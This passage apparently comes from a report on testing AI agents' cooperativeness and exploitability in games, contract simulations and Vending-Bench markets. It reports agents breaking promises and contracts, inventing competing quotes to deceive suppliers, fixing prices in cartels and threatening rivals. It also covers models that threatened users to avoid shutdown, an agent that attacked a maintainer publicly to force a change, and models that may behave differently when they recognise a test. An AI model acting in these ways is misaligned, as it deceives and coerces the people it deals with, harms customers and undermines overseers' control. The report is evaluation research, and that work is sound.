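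The researchers made one of the four agents uncooperative by having it follow one of six strategies, such as taking more than its share while sounding cooperative, making false promises, threatening the others, or moving first so that they had little choice but to accept worse terms. Before each run, a language model wrote several plans for the agent, and the system chose one that would be profitable, persuasive and hard to detect. The system revised the plan after every round in response to what the others had said and done.

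Groups of four cooperative GPT-5-mini agents always lasted the full 12 rounds. With one uncooperative member, they lasted 6 rounds on average, and the average amount each agent collected fell from 120 to 55. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average number of rounds fell from 12 to 5.2. The resource was destroyed fastest when the uncooperative agent was greedy or moved first, and more slowly when it used deception.

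In these results, the other agents failed to contain the greedy one. A developer could therefore report truthfully that its agents always preserve a shared resource among themselves, yet the resource could still collapse after a deployer let in one greedy outsider. Because the greedy agent was following instructions to misbehave, the results do not show how often a model will turn greedy by itself.

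Stronger attacks did much more damage. Under an attack with a basic plan, the group kept 51 percent of its normal score on a combined measure of stability and fairness. When the attacking system also ranked the plans and chose the most effective one, the group kept only 27 percent. A tester who used only the weaker attack would have judged the same group nearly twice as robust.

### Opponents that adapt

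A test of exploitability should report the agent's loss as well as what the opponent gains by adapting, because the deployer bears that loss. Testers cannot be sure they have found the best possible attack, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability that may rise when someone builds a better attacker.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) presents an early design that measures both cooperation and exploitability. It modifies Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory, so that no one wins outright. Each year a player scores the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of military units it keeps, so all players do better if they disarm. But a player without an army is easy to invade.

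The researchers first had copies of the same model play together and measured how well the group did. They then replaced one or two players with agents built to exploit the others and measured how much these exploiters could gain. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both long outdated, did well when playing with their own copies because they disarmed, but most of the agents tested were highly exploitable.

Mukobi and colleagues also proved that, on a simplified board, early disarmament can be stable if the other players are ready to retaliate together against a cheat. Everyone scores more by disarming early, but this leaves time for a cheat to rebuild its army and seize territory. The packaging buyer could do the equivalent by offering good terms and withdrawing them from a supplier that abuses them.

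A recent method trains the opponent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the points it earns, so it can discover weaknesses that no designer thought of. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that initially cooperative models trained this way became opportunistic and learned to exploit even advanced models. In the same study, across three two-player games, a training method that accounts for how the other player learns produced agents that achieved more together and still resisted greedy opponents. Cooperativeness and exploitability can therefore vary independently, and a disclosure that reports only one leaves out something the developer could have improved.

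An opponent can also exploit the way an agent learns. A supplier's agent might accept a few low offers to teach the buyer's agent a habit that the supplier can exploit later. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that opponents can influence language-model agents in this way, both to exploit them and to steer them towards results that benefit both sides. The agents played only games with two options each and could not talk, so the size of the effect in a real negotiation is unknown. But if an agent keeps learning after deployment, an exploitability test done beforehand may soon be out of date.

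Agents can also learn to recognise an exploiter. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), groups of agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly worked against the rest. Agents that kept explicit trust scores identified the exploiter within a few games. The best way of assessing trust varied by model, but an established reputation formula was reliable in every condition. This protection takes several encounters to work, so it would not help a buyer that meets a dishonest supplier only once.

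### Whether simple games mislead

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that toy experiments with current models cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The experiments above support much of this argument, some parts more strongly than others.

The games are too simple to generalise from, while richer scenarios are hard to interpret because poor reasoning can look like a lack of cooperation. In the shared-resource simulation, for example, groups of Mistral-7B, a small model, exhausted the resource after about one round whether or not they included an uncooperative agent. Kulshreshtha and colleagues think small models struggle to manage the resource at all, though someone who saw only the collapse might have called the agents greedy.

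Tilli also objects that models are sensitive to framing and that the famous games probably appear in their training data. GPT-4o's results support the concern about framing, since its cooperation rate and its response to defection both changed with the instructions. The effect of familiarity is harder to assess. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its frequency in training data may be one reason. But the newer models also defected in the less familiar traveler's dilemma, so they were not simply repeating training text about one game.

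Another objection is that models may be too weak at strategy for their choices to mean much. This fits GPT-4o, which ignored the payoffs and acted against its own expectations. Tilli was right to warn that such cooperation gives false reassurance. A regulator relying on GPT-4o's results would have expected OpenAI's models to be generous, but GPT-5.2 defected almost every time in CoopEval's one-round games. The objection is weaker for the newer models, which mostly defected when defection had the higher payoff and cooperated much more when the rules rewarded cooperation.

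The hardest problem to rule out is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A model that can read the payoffs can recognise a prisoner's dilemma even when the labels are neutral. Chen and colleagues propose a certification scheme in which each test uses new payoffs and wordings drawn from a very large pool. They add that a model that plays fair regardless of the payoffs reveals that it has recognised the test.

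Tilli instead proposes separately testing each property that makes an agent cooperative or uncooperative, using many different tasks. This requires establishing how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and measuring how strongly a given agent has it. The Foundation lists 27 properties in five clusters. The table shows them alongside existing related experiments.

| Cluster | Properties | Related evidence |
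|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Whose interests or values the agent serves, altruism, caring about relative position, impartiality, patience | Estimates of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead or behind |
| Understanding itself and others | Predicting others, judging whom to trust, self-awareness, assumptions about strangers | GPT-4o's stated expectations; detection of a secret adversary |
| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, keeping commitments, persuasion, coercion, deception | Scripted threats and false promises in the shared-resource simulation |
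| Norms | Concern for reputation, understanding and following norms, punishing violations, creating institutions | CoopEval's games with changing partners; the mediators its agents proposed |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals, consistency, rationality, finding stable outcomes, seeking mutual gains, judging coalitions, exploitability | Responses to changed payoffs; exploiters in Welfare Diplomacy |

This approach would have made GPT-4o's results easier to interpret. Instead of a 97 percent cooperation rate, readers would have seen that the model was averse to being ahead, did not respond to incentives and predicted others poorly. They could then have guessed that better reasoning might change its behaviour. The price-setting experiment also offers some support for this approach, because preferences estimated from one game partly indicated behaviour in another.

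But the list is a starting point for research, and a regulator could not use it as a reporting form. Many of the properties overlap, and Tilli acknowledges that findings might become obsolete if researchers have defined a property badly or missed an important one. The tendencies of current models may also be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes. Measuring exploitability still requires a simulated interaction with an opponent. Tilli would keep such simulations to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. For the packaging buyer, that would mean using its separate test results to predict how much a determined supplier could extract, then simulating the negotiation to check the prediction.

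## Experiments on promises and threats

Before buying a machine to fill an order, a supplier needs to know whether the buyer will honour the order. Games in which agents only choose moves don't show whether agents keep their promises, so researchers have added a stage where agents announce what they will do. Agents told to maximise their own payoff often break their promises when nothing enforces them. There is much less evidence on threats. Researchers have recorded agents making threats but have rarely measured how often agents give in to them.

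### Promises that cost nothing to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once. A model saw an announcement of every player's intended move, including its own, and then chose its actual move in private. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because they are not binding and don't directly change anyone's payoff. The researchers wrote the announcements so that every model faced the same promises. They tested all the distinct combinations of announcements, asked each model five times and used its most common answer.

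On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. The table gives the rates in groups of five for three of the nine models.

| Game | What each player chooses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to bear a cost that spares the group a larger one | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 40% | 50% | 20% |
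| El Farol bar | Whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when under half the group goes | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 57% | 78% | 38% |
| Public goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pot | 48% | 83% | 0% |
| Weakest link | How much costly effort to make when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 50% | 83% | 3% |

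In the public goods game, a player can promise any whole number of tokens from 0 to 5, and giving nothing always earns the most. An agent that always gave nothing would break five promises in six, or 83 percent. GPT-5 broke its promises at that rate. It seems to have kept only its promises to give nothing, so a published score of "83 percent broken, 17 percent kept" would make it look more reliable than it was.

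Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises, 29 percent on average across all games and group sizes, but that does not necessarily make it more trustworthy. Its five answers to the same question all agreed only 22 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also often kept a promise when breaking it would have earned more without hurting the group, so it may have kept some promises because it failed to find the best move.

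Shi and colleagues also found that models broke their promises 73 percent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, but 38 percent of the time when their gain would harm the group. This suggests some restraint, but GPT-5 showed none in the public goods game, where every profitable breach harms the group. Group size made little difference to the average rate.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5.1, to review the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning usually did not acknowledge that a promise was being broken. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly optimising their payoffs without reflection, and that looking for explicit talk of deception would miss most breaches. But the prompt told the models to maximise their payout and asked only for brief reasoning, and the models had not chosen to make the promises.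 A buying agent that had made its own promise and been told to protect a long-term relationship might behave differently.

### Planned and impulsive breaches

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make their own promises. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, played the same six games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its move after seeing what the others had announced.

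Comparing the three stages distinguishes planned breaches from impulsive ones. Suppose an agent announces that it will order the cheap dish, then orders the expensive one. The breach was planned if the agent's private plan was to order the expensive dish, and impulsive if it had planned to order the cheap dish but changed its mind after the announcements. For the packaging supplier, a planned breach means that the promise was false from the start, while an impulsive one means that later events can undo a sincere promise.

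In the settings where agents broke the most promises, more than 90 percent of the breaches were planned, except for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5 percent were. In that game, GPT-5.2 mostly changed its choice after hearing from the other agents. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

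No model broke promises at a stable rate across games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in the weakest-link game and 62 percent in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10 percent in the fishing game to 99 percent in the bar game. A single promise-keeping score would therefore depend mainly on which games the tester chose.

The rate also doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick each broke more than 96 percent of their promises when playing with copies of themselves. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, so each earned 2 points a round. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned almost 3 points each, close to the best result the group could share equally.

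### What repetition changed

Each group played ten rounds. After every round, the agents saw who had kept their word and rated how much they trusted each of the others from 1 to 5. In theory, this discourages lying because a liar loses credibility in later rounds.

In some games, agents broke fewer promises in later rounds. When copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played the diner's dilemma together, all of them broke their promises in the first round, 6 percent did in the second, and 12 to 28 percent did in each later round. In the public goods game, both Claude and GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly every promise to breaking fewer than one in ten. But GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent of its promises in every round of the diner's dilemma, and its rate in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent.

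Agents sometimes became more honest without cooperating more. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the diner's dilemma, nearly all of them began by promising cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive dishes. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they earned 2 points a round throughout because they kept ordering expensive dishes. The rate of kept promises can therefore rise because agents have stopped promising to cooperate.

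Mixing models also revealed a weakness that a promise-keeping score would not measure. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Llama tended to act as if the others' announcements were binding, so it ordered the cheap dish when they promised to, and then helped pay for their expensive ones. It did no better when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. In most of the other games the gaps were small, because believing a false announcement did not transfer money so directly to the liar.

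The packaging buyer both makes and receives promises. A test that recorded only whether it kept its own promises would not show that it believed every delivery date it was given.

### Contracts that agents can break

An announcement in a game is a weak kind of promise. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called ContractSim, which is much closer to the food manufacturer's situation. A customer and a caterer agree on dishes, prices and dates in a contract that nothing enforces, then carry it out over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. During that time, ingredient prices change, stock spoils and deliveries go missing.

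Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When supplies were predictable, they negotiated fairly efficient contracts. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Unless instructed to, the agents never added clauses for what should happen if a delivery fell short.

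To test compliance separately from negotiating skill, the researchers gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts and had them play against programmed counterparties. One counterparty kept to the contract until the agent broke it. Against this counterparty, the agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of breaching first when it played the customer, who buys packaging. It was the first to breach in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. Yet it complied on 83 percent of its turns, the same rate as a customer that makes the first five of six payments and skips the last. A disclosure that reported only the compliance rate per turn would hide that the supplier usually didn't get paid in full.

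Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42 percent of its games as supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 percent. A supplier programmed to comply broke it first in 3 percent, because bad luck sometimes made delivery impossible. When the chance that a supplier could meet the terms rose from 55 to 95 percent, the models' breach rates stayed about the same, so the difficulty of fulfilling the contracts was not the main reason they breached.

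A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of suppliers'. In one case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs. It then calculated that losing those payments would cost less than making the remaining deliveries. Many human firms make the same calculation, but they usually face a court or a damaged reputation after a breach.

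Instructions had a large effect on how often agents breached first. The standard prompt instructed agents to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 3 and 13 percent. This cost the agents money, particularly as suppliers. The manufacturer therefore has some control over whether its agent keeps its commitments, but also a financial reason not to use that control. A test that used the developer's cautious instructions would give suppliers little information about an agent whose deployer had told it to maximise profit.

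The researchers also tested the agents against a counterparty that never paid or delivered. The agents withdrew in at least 89 percent of the games where they could, though not always quickly. As a supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing, while Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11 units of profit on average and Claude Opus 5 lost 20 before it withdrew. For comparison, the programmed supplier earned 49 from a cooperative customer.

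This is useful evidence about exploitability, but the exploiter was crude because it broke the contract at its first opportunity, when the agent could still protect itself. A subtler exploiter could act like a customer that withholds only the last payment, which leaves the supplier no chance to respond.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Another approach relies less on an agent's disposition to keep its word. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game in which two agents cross a board of red and blue squares. An agent must spend a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's help.

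In the main version, an agent can promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then refuse to do so. When six older or smaller models each played against copies of themselves without contracts, they failed to honour such promises 32 percent of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 1 percent of the time and Qwen3-30B 94 percent, although some failures occurred because an agent had run out of chips. Yet Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. The two tests don't measure one fixed trait, although the model versions and tasks differed.

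Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate contracts before moving. In one version, a judge model turned the contract into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation to decide whether the contract covered each move.

| Rules | Share of games in which both agents reached the goal, on boards where each needed the other |
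|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract turned into code | 79% |

Across all boards, code contracts raised the agents' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On the boards in the table, agents did worse with ordinary-language contracts than with no contract. Under ordinary-language contracts, they promised each other about as many squares as under code contracts, which was usually too few to finish. But they proposed fewer additional trades and often refused trades, saying the contract already covered their needs.

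On boards where one agent could finish alone, code contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68 percent but did not improve the stronger agent's. It is unclear whether the stronger agent was being generous or failed to see how to use its advantage, and the two explanations would lead to different predictions about a more capable model.

These results fit those of CoopEval, where contracts with payments attached produced more cooperation than any other rule. They also complicate disclosure, because suppliers have less need to know whether the manufacturer's agent tends to pay when the money is held in escrow and released automatically on delivery. Suppliers still need to know whether the agent keeps promises that code cannot enforce, such as one to reorder next year.

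### Reporting word and deed together

A disclosure would have to summarise this behaviour in a form that a buyer or regulator can use. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a possible format in *M3-BENCH*. Their benchmark has 24 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to bargaining and poker, and they tested 11 models and 50 people. It separately scores an agent's actions, its stated reasoning and what it tells the other players, and reports how well the three agree.

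In one sample report, an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose length it knows. In the ninth round it promises to keep cooperating to the end, and in the tenth it defects. The report scores the agent's consistency between commitments and actions at 55 out of 100, flags "surface cooperation", and advises anyone who uses the agent in such settings to make the end date unpredictable or add a penalty for defecting.

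The wording of a promise also matters. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. A judge model scored the strength of Kimi's commitments at 79 in the first three rounds, 55 in the next six and 22 in the last, while Kimi's tone remained fairly friendly. Kimi avoided a clear promise about the final round, so a test that counted only broken explicit promises might have given it a good score.

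People were much more consistent than the models across actions, reasoning and words, although the best models outscored people on the tasks. A human baseline would therefore be helpful in any report, since without one a reader can't easily tell whether 55 out of 100 is bad.

The format also has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the reasoning and was one of the models tested. Xie and colleagues found strong agreement with human raters and no significant favouritism, but a regulator would probably want an independent judge. The reasoning scores are also useful only if an agent's stated reasons are informative. The comparison between promises and actions is easier to verify, and the packaging supplier could check it against its own records.

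### Agents that make threats

The best-known tests of AI threats are blackmail scenarios. In experiments Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several developers threatened a user to avoid being shut down. These scenarios are now mainly of historical interest as measurements. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on them with its newer Claude models.

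The summer 2026 study's four main case studies cover other failures in simulated workplaces: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information. None tests how often a model makes threats. The closest result is a single run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In that run the user wanted the threat, whereas in the older scenarios the model made one for its own purposes. A regulator would need to know about both, because a deployer can prevent only the first by choosing its users carefully.

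Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer personally, to force them to accept it. This is more like a commercial dispute than the shutdown scenarios are, because the agent was trying to get something from an outsider who had refused it.

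The study's method could be adapted to threats in bargaining, but its frequency estimates call for some caution. An automated auditor ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model classified the results. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, often by adjusting them against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had found the scenarios in which it fails. Twenty runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model made no threats in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 16 percent under the study's 95 percent interval.

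These cases don't show how often a buying agent would threaten a supplier over a late delivery. Some bargaining threats, such as a warning that the buyer will go elsewhere, can be lawful and even reasonable. A useful test would count such threats separately from threats to expose private information or damage the supplier's systems.

### Agents that receive threats

Few experiments measure how often current agents concede to commercial threats. The nearest evidence comes from a simulated nuclear crisis and a study of how to make threats less harmful.

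In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne could compare the two to see when a model was bluffing. The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate.

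No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. The bargaining theory described earlier predicts that a credible threat is more likely to succeed, so these agents either valued concessions very differently from the buyer in that example or did not weigh threats the way the theory assumes.

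Deadlines changed the models' behaviour considerably. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Payne describes it as passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant certain defeat. A test without a deadline might therefore miss how an agent behaves under one.

AI purchasing agents may still give in to threats. The models in the crisis games played heads of state who could lose allies or their regime by backing down, and every game had a winner and a loser. An agent instructed to keep a factory supplied has less to lose from paying 8 percent more. The games do show, however, that an agent can respond to threats with something worse than a concession.

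*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) provides a better model for a test, although its experiment had another purpose. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. Suppose a supplier threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's agent treats the supplier burning $100 as equally bad, the supplier can threaten to do that instead. The supplier is just as likely to win a concession, but if the agent refuses and the supplier follows through, the manufacturer suffers no harm.

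Researchers wrote 101 scenarios in which an agent either gives in or refuses. Each scenario has one version with an ordinary threat, one with a substitute threat that would be equally burdensome for the threatener to carry out, and one with a pointless threat that harms nothing the agent should care about. Simply telling a model to treat the first two alike worked much less well than retraining it. A three-step procedure worked about as well as retraining and had the fewest side effects. It detects a substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and asks for a decision in a fresh conversation where the model can't see that the substitute threat was harmless.

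The main result is how closely an agent's responses to the two kinds of threat match. An agent could respond alike to both and still concede too often. Surrogate goals also work only if the threatener believes the agent has them, so a manufacturer that used one would have to tell its suppliers and give them some way to verify it.

### What a valid test of threats would vary

If the packaging buyer pays 8 percent more after a threat, it may have given in to the threat, or it may have thought the new price was fair. To tell which, a tester needs a matched version in which the supplier asks for the same increase without a threat. Another version should include a truthful warning, for example that the supplier has run out of cardboard and can deliver only at a higher cost. Ignoring such warnings could be as expensive for an agent as being easy to intimidate.

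Four other features probably matter most.

| Feature to vary | Example for the packaging buyer | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The supplier demands 100; a stopped delivery costs the buyer 50, 150 or 1,500 | Does the agent compare the cost of paying with the cost of refusing? |
| Credibility | The supplier has carried out none, half or all of its earlier threats | Does the agent distinguish a bluff from a serious threat? |
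| Repetition | The supplier returns every week, or never again | Does one concession lead to larger demands and further concessions? |
| Whose money is at risk | The loss falls on the manufacturer, on another firm or only on the agent's score | Does the agent give away other people's money more readily? |

The last feature is easy to overlook because most games reward the agent directly with points. A deployed agent spends its user's money, and may concede just to finish its task. It might also protect its user by passing the harm to someone else, such as by cancelling another customer's delivery. The test should therefore let the agent retaliate, look for another supplier, or ask a person to decide, as well as concede or refuse. A deployer may well prefer that the agent ask a person.

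Like tests of exploitability, experiments with repeated interactions need an opponent that adapts. A supplier that wins an extra 2 percent with a mild threat will probably ask for 4 percent next time, so the tester should report the total amount the agent lost over the relationship as well as the share of threats that succeeded.

The test also needs enough runs to estimate how often the agent concedes. In the earlier example, threatening the buyer was profitable only if the buyer conceded more than 20 percent of the time. If an agent conceded in 2 of 20 runs, its true rate could be from 3 to 30 percent, so nobody could tell whether threatening it was profitable. With 20 concessions in 200 runs, the range would narrow to between 7 and 15 percent. The tester would need that many runs for each combination of stakes, credibility and repetition to be reported separately.

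## Market simulations and observation of deployed agents

Most of the games described so far last one or ten rounds, and the agents have no other work to do. The food manufacturer's buying agent would work for months, looking for suppliers, dealing with late deliveries and keeping its own notes on whom to trust. Simulated businesses are closer to that job. In the simulations that Andon Labs ran during 2026, agents broke promises and lied to suppliers, as one would expect from the smaller experiments. They also fixed prices with competitors, a form of cooperation that is usually illegal.

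### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for one simulated year. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves delivered goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers bargain hard but honestly, while others quote absurd prices or change the deal after the model has agreed. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

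Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these businesses at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and send each other money, but each is scored only on its own bank balance. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink, so a seller can take most of a rival's sales by charging a cent less. In the July 2026 games, according to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because every agent used a human name. They could also report rivals to management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that every report received the same automatic reply and that nobody intervened.

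The instructions encourage each agent to pursue profit by stating that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

### Results from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

All four dispositions can appear in the arena, but Andon Labs has written most about collusion and lying to suppliers. Its findings vary widely between models.

| Model | Collusion with rival sellers | Conduct towards suppliers |
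|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel | Lied about its loyalty and about competing quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | Joined cartels in early tests, accepted none in five later games | Quoted real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels when invited | No deception found, but scammers often cheated it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Invented a lower competing quote |
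| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented competing quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about thirty times | Invented price histories |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Invented a quote, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied about quotes, hid duplicate shipments |

Early in the year, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing arrangement, according to a summary by Claude World. It also falsely told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent discount.

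Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models and no deception. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. These results are consistent with Anthropic's system card, which describes the model as not very robust against adversarial agents. A manufacturer that read only about the improvement in honesty before buying the agent would not have known that it was much easier to cheat.

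Collusion returned with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In another of the company's business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that wide would appear in about one comparison in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, so the figures are only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but it wrote about coordination more than twice as often even after adjusting for email volume.

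When Andon Labs first tested GPT-5.5, the only mildly worrying behavior it found was that the model took part in price cartels. In the five games with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to join one. Both reports can be accurate, because the model had different rivals, and joining a cartel depends on who proposes it and on what terms. A yes-or-no entry for collusion in a disclosure form would have been wrong about one of the two sets of games.

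Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. These are counts, not rates, and an agent that agrees to more truces has more to break. Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This didn't win it the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000. (TechRepublic gives Opus 5's result as $11,182, but that is its average when it ran a machine alone.)

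By September, the newest models no longer formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three, but all of them deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. A packaging supplier negotiating with the manufacturer's agent could not easily detect the same deception.

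Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule matters in long simulations, where models often misremember prices. Under it, GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than any other model when running a machine alone, with an average of $15,515, so an agent could do well there without deceiving anyone.

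### Who pays when sellers cooperate

GPT-5.6 Sol best illustrates the difficulty with cooperativeness. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which every seller bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

Sol's rivals had good reason to object, because Sol gave up one cent a bottle and stood to gain nearly all their customers. But Sol's breach saved customers a cent a bottle, and they would have saved much more if there had been no agreement. If competition had pushed the price down to $1.60, for example, each bottle would have cost them 55 cents less than at the agreed floor.

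A standard cooperation score would wrongly favor sellers that charge high prices, because it counts the players' payoffs and the players in a pricing game are the sellers. CoopEval's traveler's dilemma has the same structure, since the "cooperative" move is for both sellers to name the highest price. GPT-4o was generous in the prisoner's dilemma and also charged the highest prices in the pricing test of retrained agents.

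An agent that reliably keeps its promises and carries out its threats can harm customers by holding a cartel together. In one game Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent under an agreement with two rivals, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It often threatened other agents with a price war if they left an agreed price, telling one group that its target "would bleed out first". Opus 5's broken truces, by contrast, may have saved customers money. A result for cooperativeness or commitment therefore means little without a record of what the agents agreed to and who was left outside the agreement.

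Banning messages between competing agents would not be enough to prevent collusion. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete only on price. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed explicit minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents colluded anyway, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

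Suppose three packaging suppliers use AI sales agents and publish their prices. The manufacturer could face a cartel even if no supplier proposed one, and an investigator who searched the agents' emails for an agreement would find nothing. Anthropic thinks such collusion arises partly because copies of one model tend to choose the same action in the same situation. Agents from different developers may be less likely to match prices, although several cartels in the arena included agents from more than one developer.

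### How much the instructions explain

People disagree about what a model's behavior in the arena shows about its character. The debate over GPT-5.5's results brought up a line from the agents' prompt: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Some argue that a model that bluffs under such an order is only playing the game it was given, much as an honest person may lie in a board game about diplomacy. Others reply that the players of a board game have all accepted the bluffing, while the simulated suppliers and customers have not, and that plenty of people would run the business honestly even if they were judged only on their earnings.

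The instruction to pursue profit did not make Opus 5.5 collude or GPT-6 Astra lie, so instructions alone cannot explain why other models did. But a result under a single set of instructions is only one point on the curve that Voudouris and colleagues want testers to draw. To find out how much the instructions matter, a tester would have to keep the model and the market the same and soften the profit instruction or add a rule against price-fixing.

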